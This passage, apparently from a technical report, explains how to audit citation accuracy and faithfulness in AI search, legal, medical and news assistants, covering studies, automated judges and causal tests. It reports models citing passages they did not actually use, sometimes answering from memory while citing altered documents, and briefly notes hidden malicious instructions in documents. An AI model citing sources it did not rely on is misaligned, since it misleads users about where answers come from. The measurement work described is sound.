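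People rated the answers with the least precise citations as the most helpful. The correlation between citation precision and helpfulness was −0.96, but with only four engines it is weak evidence of a general rule. Liu and colleagues plausibly explain it by noting that engines that copied closely from web pages had accurate citations but less useful answers. When they asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution. Its citations fully supported those sentences, which did not answer the question.

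These answers date from February and March 2023. Microsoft has since renamed Bing Chat, and Neeva has closed its search engine, so the numbers are now useful mainly as an example of the method.

### Legal tools sold as free of hallucinations

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research assistant, Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested both companies' tools with 202 questions, including bar exam problems, points on which courts disagree, and questions based on a false premise.

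Magesh and colleagues use different definitions from Liu and colleagues. They call an answer grounded if its key statements cite valid authority, ungrounded if those statements have no citation, and misgrounded if the cited source doesn't support them or doesn't apply. An answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which decided the point, and misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. They count an answer as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or is misgrounded, and as incomplete if it is a refusal or is correct but has no citations.

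| Tool | Accurate and grounded | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

The 33% hallucination rate is measured per answer and includes false statements as well as bad citations, so it can't be compared with a citation precision of 74.5%. The equal 17% rates for Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI are also misleading, because Ask Practical Law AI left most questions without a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about 45% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 21% of Lexis+ AI's.

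Westlaw's error rate is higher partly because its answers are longer. They averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes. By a rough calculation that treats every word as equally risky, Lexis+ AI's rate would have been about 26% if its answers had been as long as Westlaw's, so length could account for about half of the gap.

To test the labels, a fourth person relabelled 48 answers using only the written rules. The new label matched the original on 41, with a kappa of 0.77, which is good agreement for difficult legal material. The gap between 17% and 33% is too wide to attribute easily to either labelling noise or sampling.

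The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's main research tool. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access from Magesh and colleagues, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a library of practical guides. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) quotes one critic who told them to use "the ACTUAL LEGAL RESEARCH TOOL". Thomson Reuters objected, fairly, that it had never intended Ask Practical Law AI for questions about cases and statutes. It said that it had provided access to the Westlaw tool in the days before publication, but Magesh and colleagues say that access came afterwards. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that, in the retest, the Westlaw tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

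Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask. Two lawyers graded each result, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. This procedure is sound, but the company disclosed neither the questions nor its definition of accuracy. A looser definition can't explain the whole difference between its result and Stanford's, because even if every incomplete answer in the Stanford test counted as accurate, Westlaw would reach only 67%. The rest must come from the choice of questions, the strictness of the graders, or both. Thomson Reuters said the study included types of questions it rarely or never sees. An auditor could settle that point by drawing questions from customers' logs.

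In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), LexisNexis welcomed the comparison with its rival and narrowed its original promise, saying that it promised hallucination-free linked citations but not perfection. Jeff Pfeifer, its chief product officer, said that "linked" means a user can open the reference through a hyperlink, and that the company's own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination.

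If the claim means only that the cited sources exist, it may be true and still be of little use to a lawyer. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case in which another judge wrote the opinion. The citation passes a check that the source exists but fails a check that it supports the answer. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) of Thomson Reuters acknowledged this confusion and recommended the word "errors", since people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications.

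Both companies have since changed their products. LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI soon after the tests. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel followed in August 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Legal AI in 2026* describes a version of CoCounsel that plans its own research and searches both Westlaw and Practical Law. The 2024 rates don't show how often any of these newer tools fail.

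### Medical answers and news

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Wu, Wu and colleagues examined medical answers with SourceCheckup, which writes medical questions, collects models' answers and scores the citations automatically. Doctors then checked the results. In the preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), between 50% and 90% of responses lacked full support from their sources, depending on the model. For GPT-4 with retrieval, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The automatic labels agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

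The 50% to 90% figure is a share of responses, and a response fails if even one of its statements is unsupported. If a response contains ten statements, each with an independent 5% chance of lacking support, it has about a 40% chance of failing. A vendor could therefore meet a limit of 5% per statement while 40% of its responses failed. Eswaran and colleagues cite SourceCheckup for the finding that 50% to 90% of citations, rather than responses, lack full support. Under the AIS test, SourceCheckup supports that statement only partially at most.

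The largest recent audit of news answers also counts whole responses. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, reviewed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" According to DW (2025), the German international broadcaster, the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer.

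DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems. "Sourcing problems" covers missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so the 31% combines faults that citation recall and precision would measure separately. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing, according to EBU (2025).

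DW's journalists found notable flaws in 53% of the answers they reviewed. Those answers may have been worse than the ones reviewed elsewhere, or DW's journalists may have been stricter. Having two broadcasters label some of the same answers would have distinguished between these explanations.

An earlier BBC study found significant issues in more than half of answers. The EBU reports some improvement since then but warns that the two studies' results are not directly comparable. The EBU does not appear to have published a follow-up study, so its rates describe the assistants of 2025.

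### Research agents that write long reports

Newer systems plan their own research and write long reports with citations. Eswaran and colleagues note that one question to such a system may set off 10 to 20 tool calls. Many of the results are live data, such as prices, that no longer exist an hour later. To check statements based on this data, an auditor needs a saved copy of what each tool returned, because the web addresses alone aren't enough.

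They use three measures to check a long report. Coverage is the share of claims that have a citation, attribution accuracy is whether the cited evidence supports the claim, and source correctness is whether the system relied on the right source when several disagreed. If one tool returns this morning's figure for the money held in a lending scheme and another returns last month's, a report that cites last month's figure as current may pass on coverage and attribution accuracy and still mislead an investor.

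Eswaran and colleagues used a language model to check the citations and had people study the reports for other faults. The annotators found seven types of error that neither the factuality checks nor the model's quality scores caught reliably, and the errors persisted in leading systems. The test covers only cryptocurrency, where data changes unusually fast, so the errors may be less common in fields that change more slowly. It still suggests that an auditor should read some reports from beginning to end as well as checking isolated pairs of statements and sources.

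### What a high score can hide

A weak source can fully support a statement, as the web page about an invented hot-dog championship did. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds the question of whether a source is adequate for the user's purpose. Annotators can record each source's type, date and authority while they have it open, which adds little work.

Selective quotation is harder to catch. Lexis+ AI generated the claim that a new Missouri law made unauthorised camping on state land a crime, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The court described that law in its opinion but struck it down. An annotator who searched the opinion for the matching sentence would probably mark the citation as full support. Under the AIS instructions, annotators reject statements that leave out important context, but they can do so only after reading enough of the source to know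 what is missing, which for a court case means at least finding out what the court decided.

Citation precision also doesn't count statements that have no citation, which may be the riskiest ones. Magesh and colleagues found many instances in which the Westlaw tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw had marked as no longer good law. If so, a feature meant to keep overruled cases out of the citations also removed the reader's best chance of noticing that the rule was no longer valid.

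Recall counts uncited statements, but it gives every statement the same weight. An answer with nine cited remarks about a drug's history and an uncited dose can score 90%. Before looking at the citations, annotators should mark the statements that a reader would act on, and the auditor should report recall for those separately.

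## Using automated judges of support and measuring their errors

A system that answers thousands of questions a day produces more citations than people can read, so vendors and auditors often use an automated judge to label them. The judge takes a statement and its source and returns a score. It flags the citation as unsupported if the score is below a threshold set by whoever runs the judge.

Two rates describe the judge's mistakes, and measuring either one requires human reference labels. The catch rate is the share of unsupported citations that the judge flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of supported citations that it flags. Many papers treat "supported" as the positive result, so their "specificity" is the catch rate and their "recall" or "sensitivity" is one minus the false-flag rate.

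### How the judges work

The simplest judges count shared words. One common measure divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. Suppose a staff assistant tells employees, "Managers must reply within 10 days." If the handbook reads "Managers must reply within 20 days", the texts share five of their seven words and score 0.71, although the handbook contradicts the answer. If the handbook reads "A manager's answer is due inside ten days", they share one word of 13 and score 0.08, although the handbook supports the answer. Ozturk and Aydiner tried a word-based check on sources that contradicted a claim and sources that didn't address it. Its AUROC was 0.008, which means that it ranked the two sources in the wrong order in nearly every pair made up of one source of each kind.

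Embedding similarity uses a neural network to turn each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and measures how closely the two lists match. This would recognise the paraphrase, but it would probably also give "20 days" a high score, since the two sentences are about the same thing. BERTScore pairs each word of the statement with the most similar word in the source, taking the surrounding words into account, and averages the similarity scores.

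An entailment model learns from pairs of texts that people have labelled according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It can learn that 10 days and 20 days conflict. But most of the training pairs are short, so a long source with support spread over several paragraphs is unlike the training data.

Purpose-built checkers are also trained on harder cases. *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to write documents that support a fact only if the reader combines two sentences. GPT-4 then rewrote each document without one of those sentences, which removed the support. For other examples, GPT-4 summarised documents written by people, and the developers deleted one sentence at a time from each document. Trained on about 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment collection, a small model matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost, at 2024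 prices. By default, the checker counts any score above 0.5 as support.

A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge if its prompt describes the task. Such judges have known biases. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) lists a preference for longer text and for text that the same model wrote. The second bias matters when a vendor uses one model both to answer questions and to check the answers. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a newer variant, the decision model, which answers a yes-or-no question with a probability instead of writing text.

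### Eight judges on four sets of answers

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, a June 2026 study by Tianyu Ding and two colleagues at Amazon Web Services, compared these kinds of judge on a shared set of 1,610 statements with cited evidence and human labels, taken from four collections of answers. The eight automatic judges included word overlap, embedding models, BERTScore, two entailment models and MiniCheck. Ding and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8 as a prompted judge on a sample of 480. The table gives the AUROC for five of the judges, where 0.5 is chance.

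| Answers | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (search engines) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA (specialist questions) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight automatic judges on short claims but close to chance on LFQA, where BERTScore did best. The evidence averages 321 words in LFQA and 103 in AttributedQA, so the model may have failed because the support was spread over many sentences. The same model came first, with 0.80, on another set that pairs long answers with short quoted evidence, which fits that explanation. But a second entailment model with different training scored 0.72 on LFQA, so the weakness is at least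 partly specific to the first model. Giving the first model more of the text didn't help.

The prompted judge never fell near chance, and on ExpertQA it did much better than everything else. It also cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 72 of its 480 statements. The saved results don't show whether Claude refused, ran out of space or hit a software error. If it failed more often on hard statements, the table overstates its performance. Counting each missing score as 0.5 lowers its results to between 0.71 and 0.89.

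A buyer who chooses the judge with the best average on published datasets may get one that performs poorly on new data. Ding and colleagues hid each of four datasets in turn, chose the automatic judge with the best average on the other three, and measured how far it fell short of the best judge on the hidden one. With AttributedQA hidden, BERTScore has the best average because of its score on LFQA, but it scores 0.69 on AttributedQA, against 0.90 for the entailment model. With LFQA hidden, the entailment model has the best average, but its score drops sharply on LFQA. The mean shortfall from this rule was 0.172. Always using the entailment model would have reduced it to 0.112, even with the poor LFQA result. Always using MiniCheck would have reduced it to 0.044, but nobody could have known that without seeing all four datasets.

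A judge's average performance across datasets is measured on a mix of material that no customer has. A bank's assistant, for example, produces one kind of answer from one kind of document, and the auditor needs to know how well the judge performs on those answers.

Agreement between two judges also doesn't show that their labels are correct, because two models can share the same misreading. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 of the statements, they agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but much less with the human labels (about 0.47).

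### Equal accuracy, different errors

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks judges on how accurately they classify statements as supported or unsupported by a document. It uses balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of unsupported statements a judge flags and the share of supported statements it accepts, so guessing scores 50%. In November 2026 the best published average over its 11 datasets was about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson report the same score for the checker their company sells, which combines three models.

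They also give the rates behind it. On average, the product caught 77.2% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 18.1% of supported ones. Suppose a system produces 1,000 citations, 50 of them unsupported. A judge with those rates would catch about 39 of the 50 but wrongly flag about 172 of the other 950. The measured rate of unsupported citations would be 21%, when the true rate is 5%.

The rates also vary by dataset. The product caught 93% of unsupported claims from Wikipedia and wrongly flagged 29% of the supported ones. On summaries of CNN articles, it caught 58% and wrongly flagged 5%, although that set contains only 57 unsupported claims.

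Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can therefore produce very different reports. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo with a purpose-built checker whose overall score was about one point higher. On five of 14 datasets, the two judges agreed in flagging fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged. On summaries of broadcast interviews, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by about 12 points, while a version of MiniCheck with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by about 11. These are older models, but *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* also found that a 2026 decision model and a leading language model made different errors despite tying on the headline score.

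Word overlap seems to influence even the more sophisticated judges. The ones Godbole and Jia tested caught only about half of the unsupported claims in summaries and long answers when those claims copied most of their wording from the source. They also tended to reject heavily paraphrased claims that the source supported. A system that copies long passages and changes one number may therefore score higher than one that restates its sources accurately in plain language.

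Long documents cause another kind of error. Some judges can process only a few hundred words at a time, so the software splits the source into pieces and accepts a claim if any one piece supports it. It therefore wrongly rejects a claim that combines information from the start and end of a long contract, because no single piece contains both.

### The same citations, from 3% to 18% unsupported

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of system. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four openly available models answer research questions, either from a plain prompt or in the style of two published research agents, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. Five judges then checked whether the citations were supported, which is what the title means by "faithfulness". The unsupported-citation rate ranged from about 3%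 to 18% depending on the judge. The lowest figure comes from the plain prompt, so the range partly reflects differences between setups, but on the same outputs the highest rate was still three to six times the lowest.

Goo and colleagues measured the judges' errors on 137 supported and 71 unsupported pairs from SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels. For three of the judges, they also report how many of 300 citations from the research agents each flagged.

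| Judge | Catch rate on SciFact | False-flag rate on SciFact | Flagged among 300 agent citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small purpose-built checker | 53.5% | 10.2% | 4.3% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 91.6% | 50.4% | not given |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 91.6% | 54.0% | 6.7% |
| Ragas | 95.8% | 70.1% | not given |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 97.2% | 75.2% | 17.7% |

The judges also flagged mostly different citations. AttrScore flagged 13 of the 300 and GPT-4o flagged 20, but the published agreement figures imply that only five were on both lists. A reviewer who read only GPT-4o's list would not see the other eight that AttrScore flagged.

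Goo and colleagues attribute most of the spread to strict judges rejecting good citations, and point to SciFact, where DeBERTa wrongly flagged 75% of supported citations and caught 97% of unsupported ones. They may be right about the direction of the error, but that false-flag rate can't apply to the agents' citations. At those rates, DeBERTa would flag at least 75% of any collection, and it flagged only 17.7% of the agents' citations.

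### Correcting the flagged rate

Epidemiologists have long had a correction for imperfect tests, which estimates how many people have a disease from the share who test positive. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for automated judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. The flags come from two groups, the unsupported citations that the judge catches and the supported ones that it flags by mistake. If *u* is the true unsupported rate, then

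> flagged rate = catch rate × *u* + false-flag rate × (1 − *u*)

and solving for *u* gives

> *u* = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Suppose a judge flags 125 of 1,000 citations as unsupported. Reviewers label another 400 citations, chosen at random from the same system, and find 40 unsupported and 360 supported. The judge flags 32 of the unsupported citations and 18 of the supported ones, so its catch rate is 80% and its false-flag rate is 5%. The corrected share of unsupported citations is (0.125 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 10%.

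The confidence interval must account for errors in all three measured rates. Lee and colleagues' method gives an interval of about 6% to 15%. An interval based only on the 1,000 machine labels would run from 10.6% to 14.7%, which looks more precise but doesn't contain the corrected estimate. The 400 human labels alone would give 7.4% to 13.3%, which is narrower than the corrected interval, so the correction is useful mainly when the judge will also check later batches from the same system. There are other ways to combine a judge with a human sample.

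When an auditor borrows the SciFact error rates in the table, the formula gives negative shares of citations. For AttrScore, it gives (0.043 − 0.102) ÷ (0.535 − 0.102), or about −14%. It gives about −126% for GPT-4o and about −260% for DeBERTa. A negative share is impossible, so at least one of the formula's inputs must be wrong for the outputs being audited.

Sampling error could explain the AttrScore result. AttrScore raised only 13 flags, and its false-flag rate on a second, larger part of SciFact was only 5.8%, which raises the estimate to about −4%. Sampling error can't explain the other two results. If GPT-4o flagged 54% of supported citations, it would have flagged more than 160 of the 300, but it flagged 20. The agents wrote their sentences with the passages in front of them and probably stayed close to the wording, which would make their supported citations much easier to recognise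 than SciFact's.

The formula gave an impossible result here only because the mismatch was so large. A smaller mismatch would produce a wrong answer that looks reasonable. Software can also hide an impossible result. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0% and 100%, which is sensible when chance pushes an estimate slightly past those limits, but here it would turn an impossible result into a perfect score.

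Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the new outputs contain more or fewer unsupported citations than the labelled set. It assumes only that the judge's error rate for each kind of citation, supported or unsupported, is the same in both sets, so neither kind can be harder or easier to judge in the new outputs.

That assumption can also fail when two systems answer the same questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology exam questions, where the true accuracy of one was 4.8 points higher. One judge's raw labels put the better model 13 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points lower, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge flagged the better model's right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, but was moderately good at telling the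 other model's apart.

Fiedler's judges graded exam answers, but the same correction formula applies to citations. The formula divides by the gap between the catch rate and the false-flag rate, so a small gap magnifies every error. With a gap of 10 points, a one-point mistake in the false-flag rate moves the corrected rate by almost 10 points. An auditor who compares two vendors therefore needs human labels for both and should report the gap for each. If either gap is small, the auditor should make a weaker claim.

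### A threshold with a guaranteed catch rate

An auditor or operator may care less about the exact rate than about stopping bad citations before anyone relies on them. Goo and colleagues propose a guard for this. The operator chooses alpha, the share of unsupported citations that may go unflagged, and the guard sets the judge's threshold to match. People then review the citations it flags. The method, called conformal prediction, works with any judge that gives a score.

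The operator first collects *n* citations that human reviewers have labelled unsupported, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

> *k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − alpha), rounded up to a whole number

For 99 unsupported citations and an alpha of 0.10, *k* is 100 × 0.90, or 90. The guard flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99 scores.

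Suppose a new unsupported citation comes from the same source as the 99. Its score is then equally likely to fall into any of 100 positions, from below all 99 scores to above them all. In 90 of those positions it is no higher than the 90th score, so the guard flags it with a probability of at least 90%. This holds however good the judge is and however its scores are distributed. With fewer than nine labelled citations, *k* would be larger than *n*, and the guard could guarantee 90% only by flagging everything.

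The guarantee covers only the share of unsupported citations that the guard catches. It doesn't limit how many of the guard's flags are false, and it doesn't mean that 90% of the citations that pass are good. The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 that the operator might have drawn. Any one set will usually give a catch rate between about 83% and 95%.

A poor judge can meet the guarantee by flagging many citations, which gives reviewers more to check. With the threshold set for a 90% catch rate, the guard in Goo and colleagues' study flagged 2.5% of citations from the plain prompt, 3.3% from the OpenScholar setup and 6.1% from the PaperQA2 setup. Nobody labelled those citations by hand, so the share of false flags is unknown, but reading three to six citations in every hundred takes little work.

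Those low figures depended on easy examples. To get unsupported citations for setting the threshold, Goo and colleagues paired statements with unrelated passages from the same research paper. The judge gave these pairs an average score of 0.20. SciFact's unsupported claims, whose sources are on topic but contradict them, averaged 0.50. The threshold that caught 90% of the easy cases caught only 37% of the 71 hard ones.

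Resetting the threshold on the hard cases brought the catch rate back to 90%, but the guard flagged about 46% of the agents' citations. If 5% of those citations were unsupported, at least 41 of every 46 flags would be false. Goo and colleagues regard SciFact as close to the worst case and expect real errors to fall between the two sets. An operator would have to label some of their own citations to find out where.

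They advise labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system that the guard will protect. But the judge flags only citations with low scores, so this sample would exclude the unsupported citations with high scores, which the guard is most likely to miss, and the threshold would come out too low. Sampling from all citations avoids this problem but requires far more labelling. If 5% of citations are unsupported, reviewers would have to label about 2,000 to find 99 unsupported ones.

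The guard also tries to repair a flagged citation by changing it to cite another retrieved passage that supports the statement. Like any citation added after the statement was generated, a repaired citation helps readers check the fact but isn't evidence of where the statement came from.

### The minimum record for a reported rate

A rate from an automated judge means little without the judge's name, exact version and prompt. Goo and colleagues ran AttrScore on the same 802 claims with two different prompts. With one prompt, it caught 48% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 6% of the supported ones; with the other, it caught 72% and wrongly flagged 13%. Hobbs and Hinson used date-stamped versions of the hosted models in their product and checked after every 500 claims that the models hadn't changed. They still warn that an exact rerun may become impossible.

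The record should also give the threshold, how the software handled long sources, and the number of items without a score. Goo and colleagues found that cutting each source off at a fixed length raised the apparent unsupported rate severalfold. Above all, the record needs local human labels, meaning labels for outputs of the system under audit, with the catch rate and false-flag rate that they gave. For the worked example, with invented details, it might read:

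> The judge was the 3 March release of Model X, with a threshold of 0.5. The full prompt is attached. The judge read every source in full and returned a score for all 1,000 citations, which were drawn at random from version 4.2 of the assistant. It flagged 125 of them (12.5%). Two reviewers labelled 400 other citations from version 4.2. The judge flagged 32 of the 40 unsupported ones and wrongly flagged 18 of the 360 supported ones. Correcting for these errors gives an unsupported-citation rate of 10%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 15% that allows for sampling error in both sets.

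## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

A support check can't show that the model used the source. Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful only if, besides supporting the statement, the source was present and had a causal effect on it. They derive two predictions for testing that effect. If somebody alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or base it on something else. If somebody adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay where it was. A citation that fails either test is suspect, but one that passes both may still be unfaithful.

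### Planting the answer's words in another passage

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a small open model who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight* and gave it five passages. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 was the plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan copied four words of the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there.

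The moved citation suggests that the model selects citations partly by matching words. It doesn't show that the answer came from training, because the model could have taken Ledger's name from passage 1 and then attached the wrong number. Either way, the citation misleads readers about the answer's source.

Wallat and colleagues devised this test and ran it on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They took short statements, usually two to four words long, from its answers and planted them in other documents. When they planted a statement in a randomly chosen document, the model cited that document for the statement in 12% of cases. The rate was 55% for documents the model had already cited for something else, and 57% for documents it had judged relevant but not cited.

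Their abstract overstates the result by claiming that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is the share of rigged cases in which the model cited the rigged document, and an ordinary document rarely contains a fragment of the answer the model is about to write.

### Why planting needs a control run

A raw planting rate includes citations that the model would have given anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore add a control run, which uses the same documents without the planted words, and subtract:

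> attributable rate = citation rate with planting − citation rate without planting

The table gives their results for the same small model on questions people had typed into Google. The second and third rows use the same 69 cases but count citations differently.

| Where the words went | What counted as a citation | With planting | Without planting | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage that the answer had not cited | A citation for the same claim | 52 of 371 (14.0%) | 0 of 371 | 14.0 points |
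| A passage that the answer had cited for another sentence | A citation anywhere in the answer | 58 of 69 (84.1%) | 69 of 69 (100%) | −15.9 points |
| A passage that the answer had cited for another sentence | A citation for the same claim | 9 of 69 (13.0%) | 0 of 69 | 13.0 points |

Khan and Bhuyan could work out the control result for uncited passages without running it. Deleting the planted words restores the original prompt, and they had set the model to give the same answer to the same prompt every time. They had chosen these passages because that answer did not cite them for the claim, so the whole 14% (95% interval 10.4% to 17.8%) is an effect of planting.

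Khan and Bhuyan selected all 69 passages because the model had cited them before any words were planted, and it stopped citing 11 of them afterward. Without a control, the 84% could be mistaken for evidence of widespread unfaithful citation. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the claim whose words they had planted, the effect was 13 points, close to the result for uncited passages, so the negative rate doesn't mean that planting made the model more faithful.

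The 57% for Command R+ came from documents that the model had not cited, so the lack of a control probably weakens this result only slightly. This assumes that Command R+ gave repeatable answers and that Wallat and colleagues counted only citations for the planted statement, as their description suggests.

They also seem to have scored only the answers that repeated the old statement. For random documents, they report 116 citations out of 936, although they had prepared 1,344 cases. Khan and Bhuyan object to this filter because a model that wrote a statement once will often write it again even when it hasn't been planted. But the old statement reappeared in 63% to 70% of cases, so counting every case would lower the 57% only to between 36% and 40%.

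Khan and Bhuyan's 14% and the 57% come from tests with different models and citation rules, so the 14% does not correct the 57%. Khan and Bhuyan used models with 7 billion parameters, about a fourteenth of the size of Command R+. They also required exactly one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to displace the original to be cited. Command R+ can attach several documents to one statement, so the planted document could appear beside the original. Neither figure measures the rate for products on sale now.

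The rate also depends on the material. For the same small model, it was 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of questions about Wikipedia, but 2.9% on a set that used web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from this model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The test could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it may have missed small improvements. Still, a vendor can't use a rise in answer accuracy as evidence that its citations have become more faithful.

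Planting also creates unnatural text, which a model may handle differently from ordinary writing. For example, "Heath Ledger plays the" is an unfinished phrase at the end of a cartoon summary. Khan and Bhuyan always planted at the end of a passage, so any tendency to cite passages for their last words would affect the result. They also acknowledge a more forgiving explanation, that the model may have been clumsily following instructions. Their prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and planting had put some of the claim's words in passage 4. An auditor could instead plant a complete sentence that doesn't support the answer, such as "Heath Ledger was at the party", vary its position, and read the cases in which the citation moves.

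### Changing a fact in the source

Planting tests how a model chooses a citation. An auditor can find out where the answer came from by changing a fact in the documents. Abbas and colleagues looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They counted the new answer as coming from the passages if it gave the false number, and from memory if it gave the original.

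When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote that the phone came out on 29 June 1967. When altered passages dated the founding of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model wrote the usual date, 1037, but cited two of those passages.

Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the tested claims came from memory. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of those claims carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. A citation was therefore almost no indication that the model had used the documents.

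The result depends on how large the change is. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the dates were two to five years from the truth, and 16.3% of the time when they were 120 to 200 years off. Part of the higher figure reflects the test's implausible dates, which a model is right to reject, so small changes give a better estimate of how often it answers from memory.

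The auditor also has to change the fact everywhere it appears. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the passages but not their titles, so "2016 Summer Olympics" still appeared above a passage that gave the year as 2029. Correcting this lowered the rate for the same Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. In a company's files, the old fact could also remain in a file name, a caption or an email attachment.

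Larger models may detect the edit. In about a quarter of its cases, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model output the false number along with the true one and a warning that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. An auditor should report them separately, because a user who sees the warning is better informed than one who sees only the false number.

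Changing a fact in the document shows whether the model follows the document or its memory when the two conflict. In normal use they usually agree, and both may contribute to the answer. A model may also follow the document even when it can recall the fact from memory. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could give the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages on 191 of them. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the best available signals detect what a model could recall, not which source it used to answer.

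### Removing a source

Another approach is to delete the source and see whether the model still gives the same answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe a more detailed version that scores every sentence in the supplied text. The software works in four steps:

1. It splits the text into sentences and deletes a random selection of them.
2. It calculates how probable the original answer would be with only the remaining sentences. It doesn't ask the model for a new answer.
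3. It repeats this with other random selections, usually at least 32 times.
4. It gives each sentence a weight, so that adding up the weights of the remaining sentences predicts the probability of the answer.

The prediction uses log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because a sum of weights can fall outside the 0-to-1 range of a probability *p*. The software pushes most of the weights to zero, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to score 98 sentences. A large positive weight means deleting the sentence would make the answer much less likely.

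ContextCite can find a source that the model used but misstated. If a report says that sales fell by 5% and the model writes that they rose by 5%, a search for a supporting sentence finds nothing, but removing sentences from the context can identify the one that led to the error. ContextCite can also expose malicious instructions hidden in a document, which it gave the highest weight more than 95% of the time in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests.

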